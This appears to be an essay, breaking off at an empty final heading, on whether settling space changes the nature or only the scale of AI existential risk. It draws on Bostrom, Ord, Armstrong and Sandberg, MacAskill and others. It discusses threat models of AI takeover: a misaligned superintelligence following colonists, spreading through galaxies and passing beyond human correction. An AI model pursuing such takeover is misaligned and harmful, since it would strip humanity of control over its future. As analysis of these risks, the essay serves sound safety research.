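# Does Expansion into Space Change the Nature of AI Risk or Only Its Scale?

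## The question and the terms it needs

Writers on humanity's long-term future often discuss space settlement and advanced AI together, because many people hope that settling space will protect humanity from disasters such as those AI might cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, sees Mars as insurance, since people there could carry on if something destroyed civilisation on Earth. In 2012 Musk explained the plan to Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, during Hassabis's tour of a SpaceX site. Hassabis answered that it would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists to Mars and destroy them there too. According to Gizmodo, which cites the New York Times, Musk had not thought of this and had no reply, and he invested in DeepMind soon afterwards.

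Both men had a point. A Martian city that grew its own food would survive an asteroid striking Earth. But an AI system consists of software and the machines that run it, and a colony in touch with Earth receives software by radio and machines by rocket. In an interview with Tablet magazine, Musk named natural disasters, world war and uncontrolled AI as risks to humanity, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество*, 2026). A city on Mars seems a good safeguard against natural disasters and a fair one against world war, but it is much less clear whether it would protect humanity from uncontrolled AI at all.

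The wider literature is similarly divided. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) presents settlement as a refuge, since a civilisation on several worlds is less likely to lose them all at once. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, focus more on the stakes. They argue that most of the good or harm the future could hold lies in scenarios where people or their successors settle space, because those scenarios contain most of the beings. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in *Nautilus* that spreading out could make humanity's annihilation more likely.

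All three could be right at once, about different dangers or different distances. It is harder to settle whether expansion changes the nature of AI risk or only its size, and the answer affects what safety work is needed. If only the size changes, the work that makes sense on one planet still makes sense for many, and is worth more. But a change in nature may require some work that nobody on a single planet would have reason to do.

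### Risk, misalignment, takeover and self-improvement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The second part of this definition covers cases in which people survive but can never recover what they lost, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, distinguishes the catastrophe, which is the event, from the risk, which is the chance of it. This distinction is useful here because expansion into space might change the chance, the event or both.

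Bostrom's wording leaves one case unclear. If an AI killed everyone and then spread through the galaxy, intelligent life from Earth would, in a sense, still exist and flourish. Bostrom nonetheless listed a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind among the sudden extinctions, so he evidently did not count the machine's survival as avoiding extinction. Musk seems less sure. He has since suggested that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported, although he still expresses concern about AI safety. The definition in terms of human extinction and humanity's future avoids the ambiguity by assuming that an AI's survival does not make up for the loss of humanity.

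A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. It need not be hostile in any ordinary sense. In Bostrom's example, a machine's makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. People on other planets would not be safe, because the machine would use those planets as material too.

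AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, rather than people, hold lasting control over the future. Misalignment and takeover often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A misaligned system may be too weak to take over, and people could gradually hand control to systems that did roughly what their makers intended. Some takeovers would leave many people alive.

Self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes both a system modifying its own files and a system building an entirely new one, and traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design an even better one. Repeating that step could lead to an intelligence explosion, meaning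 very fast growth in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research.

Some version of the loop already operates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites AI companies that report faster internal research from using AI. It also sets a threshold for a stronger version, in which the loop would keep accelerating progress even if neither computing power nor the number of human researchers grew. Whether the loop will reach that threshold is an open question. Leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on the possibility, the timing and the risks. Part of the safety concern is that an AI that accelerates AI research may not accelerate safety research, or the public's understanding, by the same amount.

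### How far away, and how long a message takes

Expansion into space has three stages: settlement of the solar system, then of other star systems in the Milky Way, then of other galaxies. The distances differ so much between stages that a claim about one may be false of the next. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance to a place also sets the minimum time before anyone there can learn of events on Earth.

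| Stage | Place | Distance from Earth | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds |
| Solar system | Mars | 55 to 400 million km | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Solar system | Neptune | about 4.5 billion km | about 4 hours |
| Other stars | Proxima Centauri, the nearest | 4.2 light-years | 4.2 years |
| Other stars | Epsilon Eridani | 10.5 light-years | 10.5 years |
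| Other stars | Far side of the Milky Way | roughly 75,000 light-years | roughly 75,000 years |
| Other galaxies | Andromeda, the nearest large one | 2.5 million light-years | 2.5 million years |

A question and its answer take twice as long as a one-way signal. Someone on Mars who asks Earth for advice waits between six minutes and three quarters of an hour. That is too long for a conversation, but it doesn't prevent Earth from governing Mars. Someone near Proxima Centauri would wait eight and a half years, and someone in the Andromeda galaxy would wait five million years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years.

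Objects travel much more slowly than signals. A spacecraft usually takes six to nine months to reach Mars, and good launch opportunities come about every 26 months. Voyager 1, moving at about 17 kilometres a second, would need about 75,000 years to travel as far as Proxima Centauri. Much faster craft may be possible, but even at a tenth of the speed of light the trip would take 42 years. A warning or a computer program sent between stars can therefore arrive decades or millennia before any ship.

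A settlement is a population of people or machines, away from Earth, that can sustain itself without supplies from Earth. A base that depends on deliveries does not qualify, and it could not serve as a refuge if a catastrophe on Earth ended them. Musk has proposed storing human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026). Such an archive might help people rebuild if some survived, but it is not a settlement because it has no population. The standard is hard to meet. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* cites Cannon and Britt (2019) for an estimate that a Martian colony would take at least one hundred years to be able to feed a million people, and it would need more than food to sustain itself.

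### Telling a change of nature from a change of scale

A change of scale means that more lives, resources or years are at stake, or that the same catastrophe has become more or less probable. If there are ten times as many people for a misaligned AI to kill, the loss is larger but happens in the same way. A fall in the yearly chance of a takeover from one in a hundred to one in a thousand would also be a change of scale, even though it would be an enormous improvement.

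A risk changes in kind when there is a change in how the catastrophe works or what can follow it, though Bostrom's scheme seems to support the objection that a large enough difference in size is also a difference in kind. Bostrom measured a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability, and then used scope and intensity alone to mark off six "qualitatively distinct" types. A genocide and an existential catastrophe are both terminal for their victims and differ in scope, but the difference in kind comes less from the number of victims than from who is left afterwards. Other people survive a genocide and can remember, punish and rebuild, while an existential catastrophe leaves nobody outside it, or nobody with the power to undo it. Four questions cover most of what has to be tested.

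*Do new kinds of catastrophe become possible?* A catastrophe is of a new kind if its cause or mechanism could not have operated before, so a familiar disaster in a new place does not count. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test, which he considers the first man-made existential risk because there was concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know the fear was groundless, but nothing people could do before the mid-twentieth century had given good reason for even a mistaken fear of that sort. The change came without any growth in the number of people at risk.

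A correlated risk is one where a single cause would destroy every settlement. Suppose that each of two settlements has a one in ten chance of destruction in a given century. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a hundred, and a third settlement lowers the chance of losing everything to one in a thousand. If the risk is correlated, the chance stays at one in ten however many settlements there are. The difference is more than a matter of scale because it affects which remedy works as well as the probability of losing everything. Building more settlements helps against separate failures but does almost nothing against a shared one.

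*Can mistakes still be corrected?* Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody gets to learn from the error. Expansion might ease this problem. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter* suggests that distant planets or outposts could serve as test beds for stages of AI development, without an immediate risk to everyone. This works only if the effects of a failed test stay there. Expansion could also make correction harder, if a mistake spread too far for anyone to undo. That is the concern behind lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain possible.

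*Who can cause or prevent disaster?* Bostrom observed that many existential risks cannot be reduced by one country, or even most countries, acting only within their own borders. A ban on a dangerous technology gives little safety if a few states ignore it. On Earth, the states that support the ban can still send inspectors to the others, put pressure on them and, as a last resort, use force. These measures take longer across space, and over great enough distances they would come too late to work.

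A clear yes to the first of these questions could matter more than three noes to the others, and the answers may differ between Mars and Andromeda.

### A second city and a second planet

If a country whose whole population lives in one city builds a second city for a million people a few hundred kilometres away, the scale of the risk from AI grows because there are more lives to lose. Little else changes for humankind. The second city creates no new way for the species to die out. An earthquake might destroy one city and spare the other, but a misaligned AI able to threaten all of humanity would reach both. If people in the second city make a bad decision about AI, people in the first can hear of it in a fraction of a second and send someone there within hours. The same government, with the same police, is responsible for both cities.

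If that million people lived on Mars instead, in a city that could feed and repair itself, the number of lives at stake would be the same, but several of the answers would change.

Expansion into space would change how the loss of Earth is classified. In Bostrom's scheme, a risk is global only if it affects all of humankind, so an asteroid that killed everyone on Earth would count as a local disaster, however large, if people on Mars survived. The impact would no longer be existential, though it would be just as likely. Expansion would also make war between planets possible, but it is debatable whether that is a new kind of catastrophe or an old kind over a greater distance.

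Whether a disaster on one world would spare the other depends on the danger. An asteroid would hit only one of them. Hassabis's objection about AI stands until someone shows why a system that had defeated eight billion people would not go on to defeat a million more on the other world.

Correction would be slower on Mars but still possible. Earth could send advice within 22 minutes, but people or equipment might have to wait two years for a launch and then spend most of another year in flight. That is a long time if the problem is an AI that improves itself in months. The second city and the second planet differ most in how easily governments could control them. A laboratory on Mars could train a system that Earth's governments had banned, and those governments would learn of it only by radio or from inspectors who already lived there. Political union would make control easier, but distance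 would still limit it.

On this first pass, a second planet changes more than the scale of the risk. How much more it changes for AI in particular depends on facts that nobody yet has.

### What sort of evidence there is

All of the evidence is theoretical, because no settlement exists away from Earth and no AI system has taken over a planet. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX’s Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* points out that even the biology is uncertain, since Mars plans rest on an untested assumption that people can reproduce and thrive on another planet. Writers therefore rely on seven kinds of reasoning, and it matters which kind supports a given claim.

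Value estimates multiply the number of beings or the quantity of resources in a possible future by that future's probability. They can establish how much is at stake on a stated moral view, but the result is sensitive to that view. In a model by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, a future in which a civilisation like ours settles space is good if one weights each animal's welfare by its number of neurons, and bad if one uses the square root of that number.

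Physical calculations of distance, speed and energy give the firmest results because they set limits that no amount of intelligence can remove, but they don't show whether anyone will approach those limits. Probability models show how the chance of survival depends on the number of settlements and on how closely the dangers they face are linked. Growth models calculate how quickly a process such as self-improvement would run for given values of its inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that researchers still have no agreed measure of the automation of AI research, so those values are in dispute.

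Feasibility arguments are meant to show only that something, such as an institution that AI keeps stable for millions of years, breaks no known law of nature. Arguments from political theory use the incentives of separate groups and the behavior of similar groups on Earth. They can make conflict or cooperation plausible without showing that either will occur. Torres's argument is of this kind, since it draws on evolutionary biology and theories of international relations. Military analysis compares the resources needed to attack a distant settlement with those needed to defend it. It can show who would win under given assumptions about weapons that nobody has built.

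## How much expansion adds to what is at stake

Estimates of the value at stake give the clearest case that expansion changes only the scale of AI risk. The simplest estimates measure a catastrophe by the number of people who could otherwise have lived in a region of space.

The best-known estimate is in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about ten trillion (10¹³). If an average star supported ten billion biological people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. Earth holds fewer than ten billion, so settlement would multiply the possible population by about ten trillion. Each century of delay would then lose one lifetime for each of those possible people, or more than ten trillion lives per second.

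His higher estimate replaces biological people with minds that run on computers. He assumed that one star could support 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁷, which gives 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster. Each second of delay would then mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives. The two estimates are vastly different, but Bostrom's argument depends only on both being huge.

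He needed some moral assumptions to convert the number of lives into an amount of value. The lives must be worth living, which he thought a weak assumption because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. A happy life must also count equally no matter how many others there are or how far in the future it is lived. He allowed both parts of this second assumption to be relaxed somewhat, since someone who discounts the future a little, or who values variety as well as numbers, would still find the loss enormous.

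Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should put safety far ahead of developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now would move the date of settlement by years or decades. If the usable period is a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses one percent of it. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point saves one percent of the whole, so it would be worth a delay of that length. Bostrom's own estimate was over ten million years.

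The number of stars doesn't affect how the loss from delay compares with the loss from extinction, because doubling it doubles both. A civilisation that stayed on one planet for a billion years would face much the same trade-off. The number of stars does affect how AI safety compares with causes such as relieving poverty, whose direct benefits don't grow with the size of the supercluster, but this is almost entirely a change of scale.

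This depends, though, on counting people who may never exist. A person-affecting view gives weight mainly to people who are alive now or who will come to exist anyway. On that view, Bostrom estimated, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps forty years from each of six billion people, a disaster roughly comparable to world poverty or disease. Settling space adds almost nothing to that loss unless some people now alive survive to enjoy it. He thought we should put the chance of that at about one percent or more, because technological forecasts are so unreliable. Anyone who accepts both the view and the estimate has a reason to want speed as well as safety, since people now alive might otherwise die of old age first.

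According to the reference entry *astronomical waste*, Bostrom's phrase strictly means the loss from delaying expansion, but writers often use it for the loss from failing to expand. The difference matters for AI because pausing development for a century would use up a tiny fraction of the available time, whereas a takeover could deprive people of all of it.

### Six hours of sunlight

Bostrom's estimates rest on the assumption that somebody can get to the stars. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) tried to show that a civilisation could reach other galaxies with the resources of one solar system. They were asking why astronomers see no aliens, and they used humanity as the worked example. They described machines that nobody can build yet but that known physics allows. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that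 machines can take over any possible task.

The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into space, where other machines turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, speeding up the mining and the production of more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a third of the captured energy would reach the planet, that a tenth of that would go into lifting material, and that half of the material would be usable. They also allowed five years to process each batch and put it in orbit. Growth is still exponential, and Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four. The resulting Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun, might give its builders a lasting lead over everybody else.

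The swarm then powers the launch of self-replicating probes. Each probe has to deliver a replicator, which would build copies of itself, and eventually a new swarm, from material at its destination. Armstrong and Sandberg gave the replicator a mass of 30 grams, including an AI and manipulator arms. To support such a small figure, they pointed out that a one-gram acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine for building a factory that makes more acorns. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed 1980 design.

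Fixed launchers would accelerate the probes, so a probe would need fuel only to stop. That fuel would make up nearly all of its mass, because a rocket's starting mass rises exponentially with the speed it has to lose. With fusion rockets, a probe carrying a 30-gram replicator would need a mass of about 20 kilograms to stop from half the speed of light, about 14 tonnes from 80 percent, and more than a billion tonnes from 99 percent. Each kind of rocket has a practical top speed, which determines how many galaxies the probes can reach before the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of reach.

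| Rocket used for stopping | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of each probe | Farthest reach, in today's distances | Galaxies reached | Time for the swarm to power every launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

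The paper's title comes from the fusion case. On arrival, each replicator would build its own swarm and send probes to the other stars in its galaxy, so probes would reach nearly every star within range after two or three generations of copying.

Many of the assumptions barely affect the result. Collectors half as efficient would double the launch time to twelve hours. A 500-tonne replicator would raise it to 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the life of a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg thought their weakest assumptions were about rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies, and both enter the calculation as exponents. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. They calculated that about 31 probes would have to set out for one to reach the farthest galaxies, and allowed forty. With ten times as much dust,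 the same formula gives roughly 700 trillion probes. They accepted that travel beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies that gravity holds together with the Milky Way, would then be hard.

The assumption about automation is more basic than the other two. Every replicator carries an AI, and machines dismantle Mercury with little or no human labour. A civilisation able to begin this project has presumably already built the kind of AI systems that people worry about. People would reach other galaxies too late to find refuge there from the first such systems, but those galaxies greatly increase how much humanity could lose to them. A misaligned AI could also carry out the plan for itself.

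Galaxies within reach add to the stakes only in proportion to the chance that somebody goes to them. Armstrong and Sandberg argued that this chance is high because expansion doesn't need general agreement. As energy becomes plentiful, a single religious movement or persecuted minority could pay for a launch, and a government that wanted nobody to leave might send probes ahead to stop anyone who tried. This argument is weaker than the engineering one because it rests on guesses about motives. But the universe would stay empty only if every group able to launch chose not to, or if somebody stopped those that did not refrain.

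### How much of the universe remains in reach

Even a probe at almost the speed of light could not reach everything that astronomers can see, because the expansion of space is speeding up. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light that set out at the Big Bang could eventually cover 62.9 billion light-years, measured in today's distances. It would have covered 46.4 billion by now, leaving 16.5 billion. Nothing that leaves Earth today will ever reach a galaxy farther away than that.

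Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than five percent of those in the observable universe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Even the lower figure is a hundred million times the number of stars in Bostrom's supercluster.

The region shrinks by about three galaxies a year, which is only one part in five billion. At that rate, losing one percent would take 50 million years, and losing a fifth would take about a billion. Ord therefore agrees with Bostrom that a tiny gain in safety justifies a long wait, though he measures the loss from waiting in galaxies that become unreachable, whereas Bostrom measured it in wasted energy.

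Speed of travel makes far more difference than the date of departure. A spacecraft that maintains a tenth of the speed of light gets a tenth as far as light does, and because volume grows with the cube of distance, it can reach only a thousandth of the matter. A craft that coasts gradually loses speed because space is expanding. This helps to explain why Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes, launched at half the speed of light, get only 4 billion light-years, while probes that fired their engines again along the way could get about 8 billion.

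These limits could be wrong. They assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density, and Ord says cosmologists cannot yet rule out the alternatives. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no limit on the number of reachable galaxies. If dark energy grew denser, the universe's expansion could eventually tear galaxies, planets and even atoms apart.

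Ord finds that a traveller who goes farther than about 8.2 billion light-years, half the radius of the affectable universe, can never come back, and no message sent after arrival will ever reach Earth. By the cube rule, about seven-eighths of the affectable universe lies beyond that distance. If an AI system went wrong there, people on Earth could never find out, let alone correct it. This is hard to describe as a difference of size, because settling Mars or even the whole Milky Way would not rule out correction from Earth. The same barrier would protect Earth from whatever happened in those distant galaxies.

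### Sharing space with aliens

All these counts assume that no other civilisation has settled the space being counted. Bostrom used a single supercluster partly because another civilisation might have settled a significant part of a larger region before people arrived. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, tried to estimate how much room other civilisations would leave.

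Suppose that life must pass through several "hard steps" to reach humanity's level, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all is then proportional to the habitable time raised to the power of the number of steps. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Some small stars last far longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future, and humanity looks strangely early.

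Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance with "grabby aliens", meaning civilisations that expand quickly, last a long time, visibly change the space they control and prevent civilisations like ours from arising there. If such civilisations will soon fill the universe, anyone who finds space empty must have appeared early. Hanson and colleagues fitted a model to Earth's history and the absence of visible aliens, and estimated that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. A human civilisation might meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

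Each grabby civilisation would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The affectable universe contains about 700 to 200,000 times as many. If humanity's descendants could expect only a typical share, Ord's total overstates what they would lose in a catastrophe by the same factor. Even the smallest share, however, is far larger than a supercluster of Bostrom's size.

The evidence for grabby aliens is indirect, since nobody has seen one. Hanson and colleagues infer from this that such aliens must expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, because we would see slower ones before they arrived. They allow for slower expansion if the changes that aliens make are subtle. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes that expansion must be visible, and argues that an empty-looking sky does not rule out quiet expansion by machines. Armstrong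 and Sandberg also thought that settling the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. An empty-looking sky is therefore weaker evidence about how much space is free than it first appears.

### Who would replace humanity

How much would be lost if humanity went extinct also depends on who else might settle space. In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that if people died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50 percent chance that another species would develop intelligence and rebuild civilisation while Earth remained habitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50 percent. On these estimates, preventing human extinction would more often change who settles it than whether anyone does.

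He illustrates the effect with a 75 percent reduction in the value of preventing extinction. That figure would follow if another species had an even chance of taking over after humans and, if none did, aliens had an even chance of doing so. Space would then stay empty in one case out of four. If the replacements would be as good as human civilisation, value would be lost only in that case, so preventing extinction would be worth a quarter of what it seemed.

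Both probabilities are guesses. MacAskill warns that whatever killed humanity would probably also threaten Earth's long-term habitability, which makes a successor species less likely. His figure for aliens relies partly on the model of Hanson and colleagues.

AI takeover is different, he argues, because an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. That would remove the one-in-four chance that space stays empty, so the long-term loss would depend entirely on how the AI civilisation compared with the human one. Suppose the human future has a value of 100, and a replacement civilisation follows in three cases out of four after an ordinary extinction and in every case after a takeover.

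| Value of the replacement civilisation | Long-term loss from an ordinary extinction | Long-term loss from AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 100, as good as ours | 25 | 0 |
| 50 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 0, no better than empty space | 100 | 100 |
| −100, as bad as ours is good | 175 | 200 |

The table does not count the people the catastrophe would kill. It shows that takeover is the lesser long-term disaster if the AI civilisation has positive value, and the greater one if it has negative value. MacAskill suspects that most readers will expect an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one. He argues that they need a reason for expecting this, and that anyone who claims to foresee this much should also be willing to judge whether some futures under human control are better than others.

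MacAskill thinks human futures differ greatly in value. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding near-term catastrophe, but the future that follows is a tenth as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would gain 20 percent of a tenth, or 2 percent of the best future's value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 80 percent of the missing nine-tenths, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. In this calculation, he counts takeover by misaligned AI among the futures worth roughly nothing, although his own argument about replacement shows that this assumption needs defending.

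Most of this is still a change of scale. Even if nobody ever left Earth, another species could succeed humanity, and an AI could run the planet well or badly. Adding billions of galaxies makes every entry in the table larger without turning a loss into a gain. But an AI that spread through space would, as MacAskill notes, plausibly keep aliens out, whereas one confined to Earth would leave the rest of space open to them. If so, expansion would close off a recovery that might otherwise follow a takeover, which is a change in kind by the test of what can follow a catastrophe. How much this matters depends on whether there are any aliens to keep out and whether their civilisation would have been worth having.

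### Whether a larger future would be a better one

Expansion across a hundred million superclusters is good only if the future it enlarges is good. Bostrom assumed that advanced civilisations would be able to make lives worth living, but some might not want to, and those in power might create enormous numbers of beings whose welfare they did not care about.

The answer also depends on how much weight suffering gets. If one unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness, a future is bad overall only when suffering makes up more than half of the total. MacAskill estimates that, allowing for moral uncertainty, suffering should count perhaps four to ten times as much as happiness. At a weight of four, a future is bad overall if suffering exceeds a fifth of the total, and at ten the threshold falls to one-eleventh. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model was similarly sensitive to how they weighted animal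 welfare.

MacAskill still expects missed opportunities for good to be more common than the deliberate or careless creation of suffering. He also doubts that anyone knows how to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, so he favours work on making good futures better, though he is far from certain. People can disagree about whether the future will be good or bad on balance even if humanity stays on one planet, but expansion makes the consequences of being wrong far greater.

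Someone who expects expansion to bring more suffering than good would have to reverse Bostrom's advice and, judging by that estimate alone, would welcome delay and even extinction. They would not have the same reason to welcome an AI takeover, because the AI civilisation would probably expand too, and its machines might also be able to suffer.

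## Whether settlements off Earth would protect people from AI

The more there is to lose, the more it matters whether settling space would also make the loss less likely. Musk and Hassabis discussed this question in 2012, and the published accounts of their conversation differ on an important point.

Hassabis's warning that machines might follow the colonists comes from the New York Times story *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), in which Musk says he wants to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk instead wanted human consciousness to survive a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk thought about it for almost a minute and decided that Hassabis might be right. He invested $5 million in DeepMind to watch what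 the company was doing.

Musk did not offer Mars as an escape from AI in either account, since Hassabis was the one who brought AI up. Musk later came to see Mars that way. In March 2023, Isaacson heard him wonder how long people had to build a lasting colony there before an AI apocalypse destroyed civilisation on Earth. UnHerd (2025) quotes the investor Peter Thiel as saying that Musk stopped seeing Mars as a political refuge in 2024 because he had come to believe "the woke AI would follow you" there. Thiel's account is second-hand, and it concerns AI with politics that Musk dislikes rather than AI that kills everyone.

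The two versions of Hassabis's remark have opposite implications for whether a colony on Mars would protect people from AI. If AI is the same kind of risk as an asteroid, a colony gives people a way to survive it. If the machines would follow people to Mars, the colony might protect them from the other risks on the list but not from AI.

### AI as the Great Filter

Astronomers have searched for signs of other civilisations for about sixty years without finding any. One explanation is a "Great Filter", a barrier that stops nearly all life before it can spread through space. The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter* that AI is this barrier. He argues that AI is so dangerous to a young civilisation partly because the people and the machines share one planet. He adds that settling other planets would remove this single point of failure, and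 that if AI destroyed one planet, people on the others could learn from the mistake.

He doubts that many civilisations get that far. AI research needs mainly data and computing power, while space travel has to overcome limits on energy and materials, so he expects superintelligence within a few decades and a self-sustaining settlement only after many decades or even centuries. Musk gives shorter timelines for both. He expects that people will no longer be in charge of the world within ten years (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*) and hopes to establish a city on the Moon in about the same time (Zimmerman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year*).

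Garrett uses the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations are sending radio signals at any one time, to check whether his idea fits the fact that we have detected none. On optimistic assumptions about how often life and intelligence arise, the Milky Way produces one such civilisation per century. If each lasts only 100 to 200 years before AI ends it, one or two exist at a time, so few that we would not expect to have heard from them.

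This result is weak evidence about AI, because anything that ended civilisations within 200 years would produce the same silence. Garrett also notes that biologists often give far lower odds for the emergence of life and intelligence, and those odds would be enough to explain the silence. A harder problem for his theory is that an AI that destroyed its makers could then spread through the galaxy itself, and Garrett thinks machines would be especially well suited to space travel. The theory therefore works best if AI usually perishes with its makers, for example in a nuclear war that military AI starts.

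His argument for a refuge could be right even if AI is not the Great Filter, but it depends on the separation between planets being a barrier to AI.

### What more settlements can and cannot remove

In the earlier example, two settlements that each faced a 10 percent risk per century from separate causes had a 1 percent chance of both being lost, assuming nobody resettles the first one to fall. Real settlements would probably also face correlated risks. Suppose a catastrophe that destroys all of them has a 5 percent chance of happening each century. Humanity dies out if that catastrophe happens, or if it doesn't and separate causes destroy both settlements. The total risk of extinction is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01), or about 6 percent per century. With *n* settlements, it is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.1ⁿ).

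| Settlements | Chance of losing all, separate causes only | Chance of losing all, with the correlated risk added | Correlated risk as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.095% | 98% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | just over 5% | almost 100% |

The second settlement cuts the total risk by more than half. The third lowers it by less than one percentage point, and no number of settlements can bring it below the correlated risk of 5 percent. People would have to reduce the correlated risk to go lower. Halving it to 2.5 percent would bring the total risk for two settlements to about 3.5 percent.

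The correlated risk stays at 5 percent throughout the table, but its share of the total, in the last column, grows from about a third to nearly all. If AI is a correlated risk, spreading to many planets would make it account for much more of the remaining risk of extinction, because other causes would become far less of a threat while AI itself would be no more or less dangerous.

Asteroids are the clearest case of an independent risk, while pandemics fall between independent and correlated. The long journey to Mars would reveal most infections before the travellers landed, but an engineered disease with a long incubation period might get through. Ord's book *The Precipice*, in a passage quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall, 2024), puts disease, war and tyranny among the risks that are "somewhat more likely" to strike other planets once they have struck one. Ord considered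 misaligned AI almost completely correlated. The only other risk he named in that class was vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything in its path.

Not every disaster that AI might cause is of this kind. Garrett gives the examples of military AI that escalates a conflict into nuclear war and a superintelligence that releases a lethal virus. A nuclear war on Earth would leave a Martian city standing, and the virus might never reach it. The military AI could well be destroyed in the war, but the superintelligence would still be operating after everyone on Earth was dead, and it could try something else on Mars. Ord's description fits the superintelligence much better than the military AI, so a city on Mars could be good protection against AI that is dangerous but not very capable.

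In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb takes a view similar to Ord's. He starts from the intuitive argument that settling space would make extinction much less likely, because a catastrophe can end humanity only if it reaches every separate "pocket" of people, and settlement would make the pockets independent of one another. He accepts this for many dangers and thinks that greater distance generally gives greater independence, but he treats misaligned AI as a plausible exception. He concludes that settlement removes only the uncorrelated part of the total risk, and adds that nobody ever thought it would remove all of it.

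If money for reducing existential risk comes from a fixed budget, every settlement leaves less for other work, and the table suggests that after the second or third settlement the money would be better spent on AI safety. Gottlieb answers, following Ord, that space inspires people, so much of the money for settlement would come from outside that budget, and the budget might even grow. He also points out that launch costs are falling and that the case for settlement doesn't depend on starting now. Waiting makes sense if the main danger is an asteroid millions of years away, but less sense if the settlement is meant as a refuge from AI, because it has to exist before the AI does.

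Gottlieb also uses the correlation to answer Daniel Deudney, a critic of space expansion who fears that colonies would escape the legal limits on dangerous technologies such as superintelligence. Gottlieb finds superintelligence a curious example because colonists would know that distance does not protect them from AI, so they would have as much reason as anyone to keep the limits. Breaking the limits would then be unwise, but colonists might still do it. Garrett expects some nations on Earth to bend the rules on AI, and those nations would be at least as exposed to the consequences as colonists.

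### Whether settlement would end the time of perils

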